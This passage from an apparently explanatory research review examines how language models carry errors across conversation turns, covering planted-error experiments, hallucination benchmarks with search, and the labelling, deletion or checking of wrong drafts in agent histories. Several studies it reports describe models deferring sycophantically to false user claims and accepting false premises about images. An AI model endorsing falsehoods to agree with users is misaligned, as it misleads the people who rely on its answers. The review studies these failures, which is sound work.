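Nam and colleagues summarise this by saying that more than 75% of wrong choices repeat an error in the context. That holds for all seven models only after ten planted replies. After two, it holds for just one, and Gemma 2 2B was hardly more likely than chance to repeat a suggestion from the user. Still, every model repeated the planted reply more often as the number of repetitions grew, and after five repetitions the lowest rate was almost twice chance.

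The researchers picked the planted options at random, so neither a longer history nor the difficulty of the questions can explain why the wrong answers matched the planted ones. A model's original accuracy on a question, which reflects how difficult the question was for it, correlated only weakly with its accuracy after the planted errors, so models gave wrong answers to questions they had reliably got right before.

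The models also answered more uniformly. Nam and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 50 questions and measured the entropy of the choices in bits, which is 2 if a model picks all four options equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. Average entropy across the seven models fell from 0.89 without planted errors to 0.47 after two, 0.22 after five and 0.10 after ten. The researchers describe this as rising confidence, but entropy measures how consistently a model answers, not how sure it claims to be. Planting correct answers also reduced entropy.

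Detectors that look for disagreement between sampled answers could therefore miss a repeated error, unless they sample from the original question without the history.

Larger models were also susceptible. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of 37% of their accuracy after planted replies and 39% after a wrong suggestion from the user.

The experiment demonstrates that errors persist. A model that gives the same wrong option for the sixth time has repeated one error, whereas a model that starts making mistakes in addition has produced new ones. Both can be snowballing, but they affect a count of hallucinations differently, because five copies of one false claim in a conversation can look like five failures of knowledge. The same caution applies to benchmarks such as HALLUHARD, in which models make their own errors over several turns.

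### Dialogues about images

A third kind of experiment plants an error that the model never made. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, built 4,992 dialogues about photographs, each with six turns, and tested 11 models on 2,000 of them. If a photo showed a cat on a sofa, for instance, the user's turns might run as follows:

1. The user asks what animal is in the picture.
2. The user asks about a detail, such as the colour of the sofa.
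3. The user asks why the dog is asleep, although there is no dog.
4. The user asks what "it" is lying on.
5. The user asks for an inference, such as what the dog must have been doing to get so tired.
6. The user tells the model to look closely at the image again and repair the mistake.

GPT-5 judged whether each reply agreed with the correct one, and its scores correlated well with those of three human experts (above 0.85). These are the accuracies of five of the models, in per cent:

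| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61 | 32 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62 | 34 | 51 | 14 | 5 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 35 | 51 | 24 | 11 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 39 | 47 | 52 | 49 | 78 |
| Seed-1.6 | 66 | 38 | 69 | 64 | 63 | 78 |

Most models did very badly by the fifth turn, though GPT-5, Seed-1.6 and Kimi K2.5 did much better. In the sixth turn, nine of the 11 models were more accurate than in the first, so they could evidently still use the image. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the growing text of the conversation had suppressed the visual evidence without erasing it.

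The questions change from turn to turn, which weakens the decline in accuracy as evidence of snowballing. Accuracy dropped by 20 to 30 points between the first and second turns, before anyone had said anything false about the photo. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to interference from the short history, but questions about fine details and positions are also harder than questions about which objects are present. The fourth and fifth questions also build on the user's false premise, so a model might well go along with "the dog must be tired" even if that were the first thing the user said. To measure snowballing, one would need to ask the fifth question both with and without the preceding turns.

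Failures cluster within dialogues. The benchmark measures resistance as the share of dialogues in which a model gets the third, fourth and fifth turns all correct. GPT-5's share was 23%, but it would have been 12% if its results on those turns had been independent. Seed-1.6's share was 42%, compared with an expected 28%. Accepting the dog in the third turn may make a model more likely to accept it afterwards, but some photos are also easier to misread than others. This is the shared-cause problem again. Every dialogue contains the false premise, so there is no clean version for comparison that could help separate the two explanations.

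### The model's own error and the user's premise

The user introduced the error in these dialogues, and going along with a user differs from following one's own mistakes. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model endorses a falsehood it would otherwise reject because the user seems to believe it. Some deference is sensible, since the user may know something the model doesn't. A model's own earlier answer adds no such evidence, so the model has no good reason to trust it more when it reappears in the conversation.

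Experiments disagree about whether a model is misled more by the user's errors or by its own. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, planted the same wrong number in mathematics problems in two ways. Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of the problems without the number, 63.1% when it appeared as a hint from the user and only 33.0% when it appeared as the model's own earlier solution. But a worked solution is more persuasive than a hint, and Lin and colleagues warn that the two conditions don't measure whether the model relies more on the user or on itself. When they trained the model to answer as it would if it had received the whole task at once, it scored 88–89% in both conditions, so training can evidently reduce a model's susceptibility to planted errors.

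Nam and colleagues found that whether models were swayed more by their own earlier replies or by the user depended on the task. On controversial questions, such as whether employers may track their staff, models reversed their position in 28% of cases when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, and in 18% when the user supported it. On programming problems, performance dropped by an average of 45% after the user's mistakes and 36% after mistakes attributed to the model. These comparisons set repeated model replies against a single user suggestion, so they don't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of repetition.

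The cleanest comparison comes from *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026), which kept the text fixed and changed only its attribution. The study recorded Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning and answers on multiple-choice questions, then showed them to the model either as its own previous reply or as another participant's solution. A note then recommended a wrong answer. When the recorded answer was correct, showing it made the model much less likely to follow the note, and the attribution made almost no difference. The rate of following the note fell by 22.3 percentage points when the text appeared as the model's own and by 22.2 when it appeared as someone else's.

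A recorded wrong answer was just as persistent. When given a note with the correct answer, the model corrected 80% of its mistakes if its own faulty reasoning was absent from the conversation, but only 23% if it was present. Part of that gap existed even without the note, because the model was also less likely to change its answer unprompted when that reasoning was present. Ni's results come from a single model and suggest that the effect depends mainly on a worked answer being in the text, whoever wrote it. If so, the "self" in self-conditioning may be misleading, since a colleague's errors pasted into the conversation could have much the same effect.

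Models' deference to users may have less to do with the user than the word "sycophancy" implies. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models on false claims from various sources. The models accepted a false claim more often from an apparently reliable source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than from the user. It made little difference whether the models expected the user to see the answer, which is hard to explain if their deference served only to please the user.

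Claude Opus 5 resisted false suggestions much better than Claude Sonnet 5, but it was also much harder to correct. In a test in which half of the suggested answers were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%.

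## Errors that recur in multi-turn conversations with search

In ordinary use, the only model errors in a conversation's history are ones the model actually made, not ones planted by researchers. Fan and colleagues built HALLUHARD to test models in conditions closer to these. Models answer hard questions over three turns, in some runs with web search, and a judging program checks their claims against the sources they cite. In three of the four subject areas, the share of hallucinated claims rises from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models conditioning on their earlier mistakes, but the questions also change between turns.

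### How HALLUHARD works

The benchmark has 950 opening questions:

- 250 on law, mostly from an existing set of checked legal questions, plus 50 that a model wrote from past California bar exams.
- 250 on research, which GPT-5-mini wrote from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers have 5 to 30 citations and the other half have more than 1,000.
- 250 on medicine, which GPT-5-mini wrote from published clinical guidelines.
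- 200 on coding in Python, R, Scala and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular networking method.

The model under test answers the opening question under instructions to cite a source in the text for its factual claims. A second model then reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question, which the first model answers with the whole history in its input. This follow-up step happens twice, so each conversation has three turns.

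For law, research and medicine, the judging program samples five claims from each reply. It searches for the cited source in up to five rounds, downloads the full text (including PDFs), and gives GPT-5-mini the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. Many older judges use only the snippets on a search page, which often leave out the detail being checked.

A claim can fail in two ways. The first is that the reference is wrong, because the source doesn't exist or its details don't match a real one. The judge is strict about this, and once rejected a citation of a physics article because it gave the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. The second is that the reference is real but doesn't support the claim. For example, one model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and wrote that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper stresses that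 the answers should not change over time.

Either failure makes the claim a hallucination. This test differs from both faithfulness and factuality because a true claim fails if the model cites the wrong source for it. It suits conversations with search, where the model chooses its own evidence, but the resulting hallucination rates aren't comparable with RAGTruth's.

Code rarely comes with citations, so the judge checks it for packages, installation commands and functions that don't exist. One such error makes the whole reply count as hallucinated.

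To check the judge, two postgraduates labelled about 120 claims from ten research replies in around ten hours. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of decisions about support. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the support decisions. Most disputes were about how literally a source must state a claim, which also divided RAGTruth's re-annotators. In law, a human checker accepted 86% of the judge's support decisions, though people who review a verdict tend to agree with it more often than people who label from scratch.

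### Results with search

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the conversations in each of law, research and medicine, and all 200 in coding. They tested two models with and without search. These are their hallucination rates, in per cent:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
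| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law with search, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding. The averages also mix two units, since the coding figures count whole replies and the others count single claims.

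For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. The judge normally counts a claim as unsupported whenever its reference is wrong, so the first two columns overlap. The last column is the overall hallucination rate minus the share of wrong references, which leaves the share of claims that failed only because the source didn't support them.

| Model | Wrong reference | Unsupported claim | Unsupported only |
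|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

Search largely solved the problem of wrong references for both models, but it improved GPT-5.2's use of the sources it found much less. Among claims whose reference passed the reference check, the share that the cited source did not support fell from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5, but only from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2.

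The choice of source may explain part of that gap. Claude more often cited encyclopaedias, and GPT research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved, although the judge could. A model that cites a paper after seeing only its title and abstract will probably get some details wrong. Citing an encyclopaedia avoids this, but a researcher might still prefer the paper.

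The newest models in these results came out in December 2025. In both the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, the more capable models hallucinated less, so later models may well have lower rates.

### What happens in later turns

Fan and colleagues publish the rates by turn only as graphs. The rates rise over the three turns in law, research and medicine, and fall in coding. In the first three areas, the judge samples the same number of claims from long and short replies, so the rise isn't due only to later replies being longer.

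Their evidence that earlier mistakes are responsible is that models often repeat the same wrong references, and they connect this to the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. These counts come from the research questions:

| Model (without search) | Wrong references in first turn | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
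| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

A wrong citation that reappears in a later turn, like the repeated answers in Nam and colleagues' experiment, is a single persistent error, not evidence of new ones. The model may not have copied it from the conversation history. If it recalls a title incorrectly, it could produce the same wrong citation in a new session, in which case the two errors share a cause.

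The seven models also repeated few of their wrong references, 137 of 1,860 (about 7%). The judge samples at most 1,000 claims from the second and third turns, so if each repeated reference came back once, repeats would make up about 3% of GPT-5.2's later claims and 1% of Opus 4.5's. The true number of repeats could be higher if the count covered only sampled claims, but unless it is much higher, copying old references can't account for a large rise.

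The counts for Opus 4.5 are also puzzling. If they come from the sampled claims, of which the first turn has at most 500, then at least 51% of the first-turn references were wrong, compared with 38.6% over all three turns. That would mean wrong references became less common after the first turn, and any rise in this model's hallucinations on research questions would have to come from claims that cite real sources that don't support them.

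These counts all come from runs without search. A model that searches again at each turn could detect that a paper doesn't exist, so it might repeat fewer wrong references, but Fan and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

They attribute the fall in coding to conversations that narrow as they go on. A user first asks for a whole program and then for a fix to one function, which leaves the model less room to invent things. The scoring could also contribute, because one error is enough to fail a reply, and a reply with fewer function calls has fewer chances to contain one. Either way, changes in the questions seem to have outweighed any harm from earlier errors.

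In the other three areas, the questions may have changed in the opposite direction. Under the writing instructions, legal follow-ups had to be specific questions about precedents, cases or principles. One opening question is whether a witness may testify that a defendant had planned to visit his mother. A model can answer that from a general rule of evidence, but it needs particular cases to answer a follow-up about how courts have applied the rule.

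Specific questions can lead models to hallucinate. In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often answered that they didn't know when asked about papers and artworks that didn't exist, but tended to guess when asked about obscure real ones. A conversation that moves from a famous result to a little-known paper could therefore produce more false claims, even if every earlier reply was correct.

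### Separating carried-over errors from harder questions

To find out why the rate rises, researchers would need to ask the third question under several conditions. Let E(q, h) be the share of hallucinated claims in the reply to question q after history h. Let q₁ be the opening question and q₃ the third question, reworded if necessary so that it makes sense by itself. The model answers q₃ with no history, with its own history, and with a corrected version of that history of the same length. The total rise then splits into three parts:

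harder question = E(q₃, none) − E(q₁, none)

longer conversation = E(q₃, corrected) − E(q₃, none)

earlier errors = E(q₃, own) − E(q₃, corrected)

Suppose that a model hallucinates 40% of its claims in the first turn and 57% in the third. Suppose also that when researchers ask the third question again, the rate is 50% with no conversation history and 52% with a history whose errors have been corrected. The harder question then accounts for 10 of the 17 percentage points of increase, the longer conversation for 2, and the earlier errors for 5. If the researchers then remove claims that merely repeat an earlier error, and these account for 3 of the 5 points, new errors caused by old ones account for the other 2.

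HALLUHARD measures only the first and last of these four rates, 40% and 57% in the example, so it can't show how much each of the three parts contributes to the rise. The second part could be negative, because a correct history may contain facts that help with the next question.

The second model writes the follow-ups after reading the first model's replies. If the first model invents a court case, the follow-up may be about how later courts applied it, and the error then reaches the first model through the user's question as well as the history. A comparison that uses the same q₃ throughout would attribute this effect to the difficulty of the question. To measure the effect, researchers could have the second model write new follow-ups from the corrected history and compare the answers.

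### Later turns with a correct history

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from IBM Research, comes close to supplying the corrected condition. It contains 110 conversations between people and a RAG system, averaging 7.7 turns each. The documents are Wikipedia pages, personal finance forum posts, US government web pages and a cloud provider's technical documentation.

Trained annotators built each conversation with a live system that used Mixtral 8x7B to write the replies. At every turn, an annotator:

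1. wrote a question, starting from one supplied in advance;
2. checked the passages that the search returned, and replaced or added some where necessary;
3. corrected the model's reply before moving on.

The annotators changed 92% of the replies. Reviewers then rejected 16 of the original 126 conversations, mostly for poor coherence or too little variety in the passages, and made further corrections to the rest.

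To test another model, Katsis and colleagues give it a conversation up to some point and ask it to answer the latest question. This produces 842 tasks. The history always contains the corrected replies instead of the tested model's own, so a model's earlier errors can't affect its later answers.

They score the search by recall, the share of relevant passages that appear in the top five results. For answers, one score combines three measures of overlap with the human-corrected reply and the passages, another comes from a panel of language models, and a third measures only faithfulness. When a question is unanswerable, a model scores 1 if it says it can't answer and 0 if it answers anyway.

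Search recall fell from 0.89 for first questions to 0.47 for later ones, even when a language model had rewritten each question to include the necessary context. Questions that depend on earlier turns, such as "its address?", account for little of the drop, since recall was only 0.48 for later questions that could stand alone, compared with 0.42 for those that could not.

The later questions probably differ from the opening ones, which came from existing datasets or from documents chosen in advance. Annotators deliberately varied the later questions so that they would need new passages. The annotators could also run their own searches and find relevant passages that the system's search might miss. This matters for RAG systems whatever the cause, because a model given the wrong passages in the fifth turn may invent an answer even if it made no earlier mistake.

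Search queries that contained several turns of the conversation did worse than the latest question alone, often because the search program kept returning the same passages.

Even when given the correct passages, nearly all of the nine models scored lower in later turns than in the first. Snowballing can't explain this decline, because the conversation history was correct. Katsis and colleagues attribute it to the need to interpret each question in light of the conversation. Harder questions in later turns could also be responsible. Most models did very badly on questions with no answer in the documents, but the benchmark's published counts imply that these are about as common in the first turn (about 7%) as in later ones (about 8%). These figures include a few turns that are only greetings or thanks.

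A model can therefore get worse over a conversation without any errors in its history, and some of the rise in HALLUHARD may have the same causes. But the scores measure different things. MTRAG's main score for later turns also penalises answers that are incomplete or worded differently from the human answer, so a lower score doesn't always mean more hallucination.

When given the correct passages, GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model, both from 2024, each scored 0.69 on faithfulness alone, compared with 0.86 for the corrected replies. Human raters saw a smaller gap on answerable questions, giving both models 3.5 out of 4 and the corrected replies 3.8.

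Researchers could adapt MTRAG to test for snowballing directly. They could have a model answer every question in a conversation, leave its uncorrected replies in the history, and compare its later answers with those it gives after the corrected history. The questions, passages and number of turns would stay the same, but some later questions would fit the uncorrected history badly because the annotators wrote them in response to the corrected replies.

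Katsis and colleagues also generated 200 conversations automatically. When they tried to make these longer, the simulated users repeated themselves and the replies became more likely to contain hallucinations. This is consistent with snowballing, but a model could also have no more supported information to give when asked the same question again. The generated conversations drew on an average of 4.6 different passages, compared with 16.9 for the human ones.

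### Labelling errors across turns

To trace an error through a conversation, researchers would need people to mark the hallucinated spans in a series of replies that one model wrote from retrieved documents. RAGTruth has such spans, but only for single replies. HALLUHARD has successive replies written with search, but a program judges a sample of their claims. MTRAG's conversation history contains replies that people have corrected. *DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has human labels for hallucinations in multi-turn dialogues that language models wrote, but the labels apply to whole dialogues instead of spans.

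Annotators of such a corpus would also need a rule for statements supported only by an earlier turn. MTRAG counts an answer as faithful if either the passages or the earlier turns support it. That is sensible when the history is correct, since the model should be able to use a user's earlier mention of living in Sacramento. In an uncorrected conversation, however, repeated errors would also count as faithful. If the passage dates the Harrow Bridge to 1932 and the model writes 1941 in its first reply, 1941 would count as faithful when the model repeats it in the third.

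One solution would be to accept the user's statements as a source but not the model's. Annotators could then mark each hallucinated span as new, repeated or dependent on an earlier one. The second mention of 1941 would be repeated, and a claim that the war delayed construction would be dependent. An invented tram line would be new, and only a comparison with a corrected conversation history could show whether the earlier error had made it more likely.

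## What happens when earlier errors are flagged, deleted or checked

A developer who suspects a false statement in a conversation can label it and leave it in place, delete it from the model's input, or check each reply before the next step builds on it.

### Flagging a wrong draft

*Contextual Drag* tests 11 reasoning models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, on science, general knowledge and code reasoning questions, and on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. The models attempted each problem both by itself and with one or two wrong solutions by strong open models in the prompt. When the prompt included wrong solutions, it instructed the models to check each one and give a verdict before solving the problem. The researchers used only problems that the strong open models solved on some attempts and got wrong on others.

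Adding one wrong draft to the prompt typically lowered an open model's accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics problems, and often by more on the other tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers tested only on mathematics, lost at most about 6 and 4 points, respectively. The longer prompt can't be the main cause of these drops, because adding a correct draft generally raised accuracy.

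Some of this loss is reasonable, since a model that can't solve a problem may do well to trust a plausible draft. The researchers therefore changed the prompt to state several times that the draft's final answer was incorrect and that the model must not copy it. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the science questions (GPQA Diamond) and the Game of 24:

| Model | Science: no draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft with label | Game of 24: no draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft with label |
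|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2 | 35.7 | 44.1 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 62.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0 | 16.9 | 32.1 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 74.4 |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8 | 49.4 | 64.9 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 74.1 |
| Nemotron-7B | 51.6 | 35.3 | 50.3 | 75.4 | 46.0 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 34.2 | 54.9 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8 | 27.1 | 38.2 | 76.3 | 32.9 | 48.9 |

The researchers emphasise that the label doesn't fully restore accuracy, though it recovered between 28% and 92% of the loss in these tests. The science questions have four options, and the label rules one out, so a model that made full use of it should have done better than with no draft at all. No model did, although five of the six did on the general knowledge questions, which are also multiple choice. For GPT-OSS-120B, the label lowered accuracy on all four mathematics sets. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems was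 44% with an unlabelled wrong draft and 25% with a labelled one, though that set had only ten problems.

A model may also find the error itself. The researchers selected the answers in which a model had correctly judged an unlabelled draft to be wrong. In these, Nemotron-7B scored 76% on AIME 2024, compared with 68% when it had no draft. GPT-OSS-20B scored 29%, compared with 52%, so it remained impaired after rejecting the draft. It recovered fully on the Game of 24, so the impairment depends on the task as well as the model. Selecting correct verdicts favours attempts that were going well, which may make Nemotron-7B's recovery look better than it is. The same bias would tend to raise GPT-OSS-20B's score, which strengthens the evidence that it was impaired on AIME.

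In the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, models that had read a wrong draft wrote solutions closer to that draft than the ones they wrote without it, even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong. The distance between two solutions is the number of changes needed to turn one solution's tree of arithmetic operations into the other's. A model can apparently reject an answer and still follow the approach that produced it.

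Withdrawing a statement can also make a model abandon an answer that the remaining evidence still supports. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) had ten open models choose the candidate with priority or, if none had it, the one with the highest score. In some cases, candidate B had both, so B was still the right choice after the user withdrew its priority, but the models chose B only 46.7% of the time. When the withdrawal changed the right answer, they were correct 93.1% of the time. Writing out brief reasoning raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence helped much less, adding an average of about 3 points over four tasks.

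### Training a model to start again

The *Contextual Drag* researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to abandon a draft once it had found a mistake. In 40,000 training examples, the model checks a wrong draft, rejects it and solves the problem as if it had never seen the draft. In another 40,000, it checks a correct draft and reuses the answer. These are the accuracies before and after training, in per cent:

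| Problems | No draft, before | Wrong draft, before | Wrong draft, after | Correct draft, before | Correct draft, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 73.1 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 70.3 | 44.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 21.2 | 27.8 | 76.8 | 49.1 |

The training raised accuracy when the draft was wrong but lowered it by 22 to 28 points when the draft was correct. Given a correct draft, the trained model did about as well as the original model did with no draft, so it seems to have lost most of the benefit of good drafts. On AIME 2024, the gain and the loss cancel out if half of all drafts are wrong. On the other three sets, more than 80% of drafts would have to be wrong for the training to raise overall accuracy. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised accuracy with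 wrong drafts by just 2 to 5 points.

### Deleting errors that had no other effect

A wrong draft can do harm even with a label, so another option is to filter it. In one test in *Contextual Drag*, the model made a plan without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft's steps that seemed correct and fitted the plan. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the science questions rose from 16.9% to 43.7%, compared with 32.1% with a label. Filtering at least doubles the computation, and it didn't always work. Qwen3-32B scored 39% on general knowledge after filtering, no better than with the unfiltered draft and below its 71% with no draft.

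Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tried deleting chatbots' earlier replies from real conversations. When a one-sentence summary replaced each earlier reply, the next reply was often as good or better, according to a judging model. Replacing the replies with a placeholder lowered quality modestly. About 36% of later user messages needed no history, which helps explain why so much of it could be removed. Deletion fails when the user refers to something in an earlier reply. For example, one user who had asked for references wrote that the second one wasn't working.

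Huang and colleagues also used a judging model to look for errors that GPT-5.2 had carried forward. It flagged 27 of 729 replies for repeating or relying on a false fact from an earlier reply. They then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the 27 replies, and the judge found no carried-over facts. This result was almost guaranteed, because the false facts were no longer in the history. It does show that length alone didn't produce the carry-over, but the new replies could still have contained other false statements.

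Developers of agents, models that act through software tools, disagree about whether to delete failed actions from the history. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), some keep them so that the model can see what didn't work, while others clear old tool results to save space. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) tested deleting failed actions that had changed nothing outside the conversation. Deleting the most recent one raised the rate of completed tasks by 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points, and deleting the last two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. Adding failures lowered the rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than adding neutral text of the same length, so the content of the failures caused part of the drop.

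*Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which tested small models, points out that deleting a failed action restores exactly the text that led to it, so a model that always picks the most probable token will take the same action again. To prevent this, the new input has to differ from the original in some way other than including the failed action.

### Deleting errors that changed something

An agent's mistake may also have changed a file, a booking or a bank balance, and deleting text doesn't undo that change. In a case from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight people. The payment app returned an error for the first payment although the money had gone through. In one run, the model looked up its past payments, found the $200 and moved on. In another, it tried again and paid the first person twice.

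Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, separated the two parts of this problem. They call the agent's history the record, and the actual state of its databases and files the world. In their first experiment, the agent had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right item for each square. They stopped 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong item, edited the record, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. The wrong item stayed in the grid throughout. Recovery is the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong squares that the model got right:

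| Record | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.1% |
| Wrong entry rewritten as if the agent had entered the right item | 43.7% |
| Error kept, with a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Error kept, with a note that identifies it and gives the right item | 65.8% |

The rewritten entry and the informative note both contain the right item, but the rewritten entry lowered recovery by 6.4 points, while the informative note raised it by 15.2 points over the neutral note. Recovery probably fell because the rewritten entry made the square look finished, so the model didn't return to it. That can't be the whole explanation, because 4.1 of the 6.4 points came from other squares, whereas most of the informative note's benefit was at the square it named.

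This edit replaces an error with a false success, which is worse than dropping the text, so the result doesn't show that every kind of deletion is harmful. The result applies most directly to software that summarises or repairs an agent's history. In a follow-up on the same 319 runs, rewriting the record lowered performance by 5.5 points when the grid was still wrong. When the researchers had also corrected the grid, the drop was 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from no effect.

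In another follow-up, a note that identified the wrong entry but gave no replacement had no detectable benefit over a neutral note (1.6 points). A note with only the right item raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unchanged record. A developer who knows that an entry is wrong but not what should replace it may therefore gain little from flagging it.

The second experiment kept the record fixed and varied the world. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents just after they had changed a database. They then chose independently whether the change was really there and whether the app's message reported success or failure. These are the shares of tasks that the two models went on to complete:

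| Message | Change missing | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Reports failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A message reporting success lowered performance by 16.9 points when it was false and raised it by 10.4 points when it was true. After a false report of failure, Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated the change. In tasks where the change had added a database entry, the model added a duplicate 51% of the time, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The wording of the failure message may account for part of this, because it also stated that no data had changed.

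Pakhomov and colleagues created these mismatches, so the experiments don't measure how common they are, but their original runs of the grid task give some idea. Agents declared 1,074 of those runs finished, and in 393 of them the grid still held a wrong item that a message had confirmed.

### Checking at each handover

The remaining option is to catch an error before the next step uses it. Singh and Pawar (2026) studied this in *The Hallucination Snowball*, using a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the result for consistency. Only the researcher sees the filings, and each later agent sees only the previous agent's text. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output for 140 questions and had GPT-4o,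 also without the filings, look for suspicious claims at every stage.

Their main example is Boeing's cost of goods sold, which was $63.1 billion. The last column gives the share of all 346 planted errors that GPT-4o detected at each stage:

| Stage | What happens to the Boeing figure | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The report gives the cost as $71.2 billion | 72.0% |
| Analyst | The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3% on the year before | 60.4% |
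| Writer | The writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions | 53.2% |
| Reviewer | The reviewer approves the analysis as sound | 50.9% |

This is a simple case of snowballing. The analyst's arithmetic is correct, but a rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before. The true cost had therefore fallen by 4%, but the writer then explains why it rose.

Detection fell by 21.1 points over the four stages. Singh and Pawar attribute this to the change in form, since a reader can compare a raw figure with a source more easily than a claim about cost pressures. Omissions may also contribute, because the rates are shares of all 346 errors and an error that the writer left out could count as undetected. In a second version of the chain, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 66% of the planted errors remained after the writer's stage, even without any checks.

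They used that second version to test automated checks. A program compared the numbers in each agent's output with reference values and passed corrections to the next agent. With these checks at all three handovers, 16.2% of the planted errors survived in the final report, compared with 58.4% when the program checked only the finished report and 60.7% with no checks. Despite the 42.2-point difference between the first two conditions, the experiment doesn't establish how much the timing of a check matters by itself, because the final check could detect errors but not correct them. A fairer test would have let an agent rewrite the report after the final check.

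The check at the first handover caught 75.4% of the errors and all three checks together caught 76.9%, so a single early check would have caught nearly as many. The program had the correct numbers to compare against, whereas a RAG system has only its source passages and a detector, and detectors miss many errors and raise false alarms.

In 87 of the 266 cases that the checks caught (32.7%), the false number disappeared but the next agent did not replace it with the true one. Partly because of these gaps, the reports scored 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, down from 4.44 with the final check. Even so, 96 of the 140 reports were free of planted errors, compared with 28 with the final check.

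Two other figures from the study are projections. Singh and Pawar project that the best detector they tried, which found 87% of errors at the first stage, would find 60–65% at the fourth. They also project that 8–12% of errors would survive in a chain of six agents with checks. The second projection is probably too low. They calculated it by multiplying the shares of errors that each check misses. For four agents, this method gives 10.6%, but the measured rate was 16.2%. This calculation is correct only if a later check catches the errors that earlier checks missed as often as it catches errors in general. In that case, the three checks would together have caught 89% of errors, but they caught 77%.

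### A constructed example

The following conversation is invented, and its replies are what the evidence above suggests a model would say. It uses the Harrow Bridge example again, but this time the passage that dates the bridge's opening to 1932 is correct. The software keeps old messages in the history and discards old passages.

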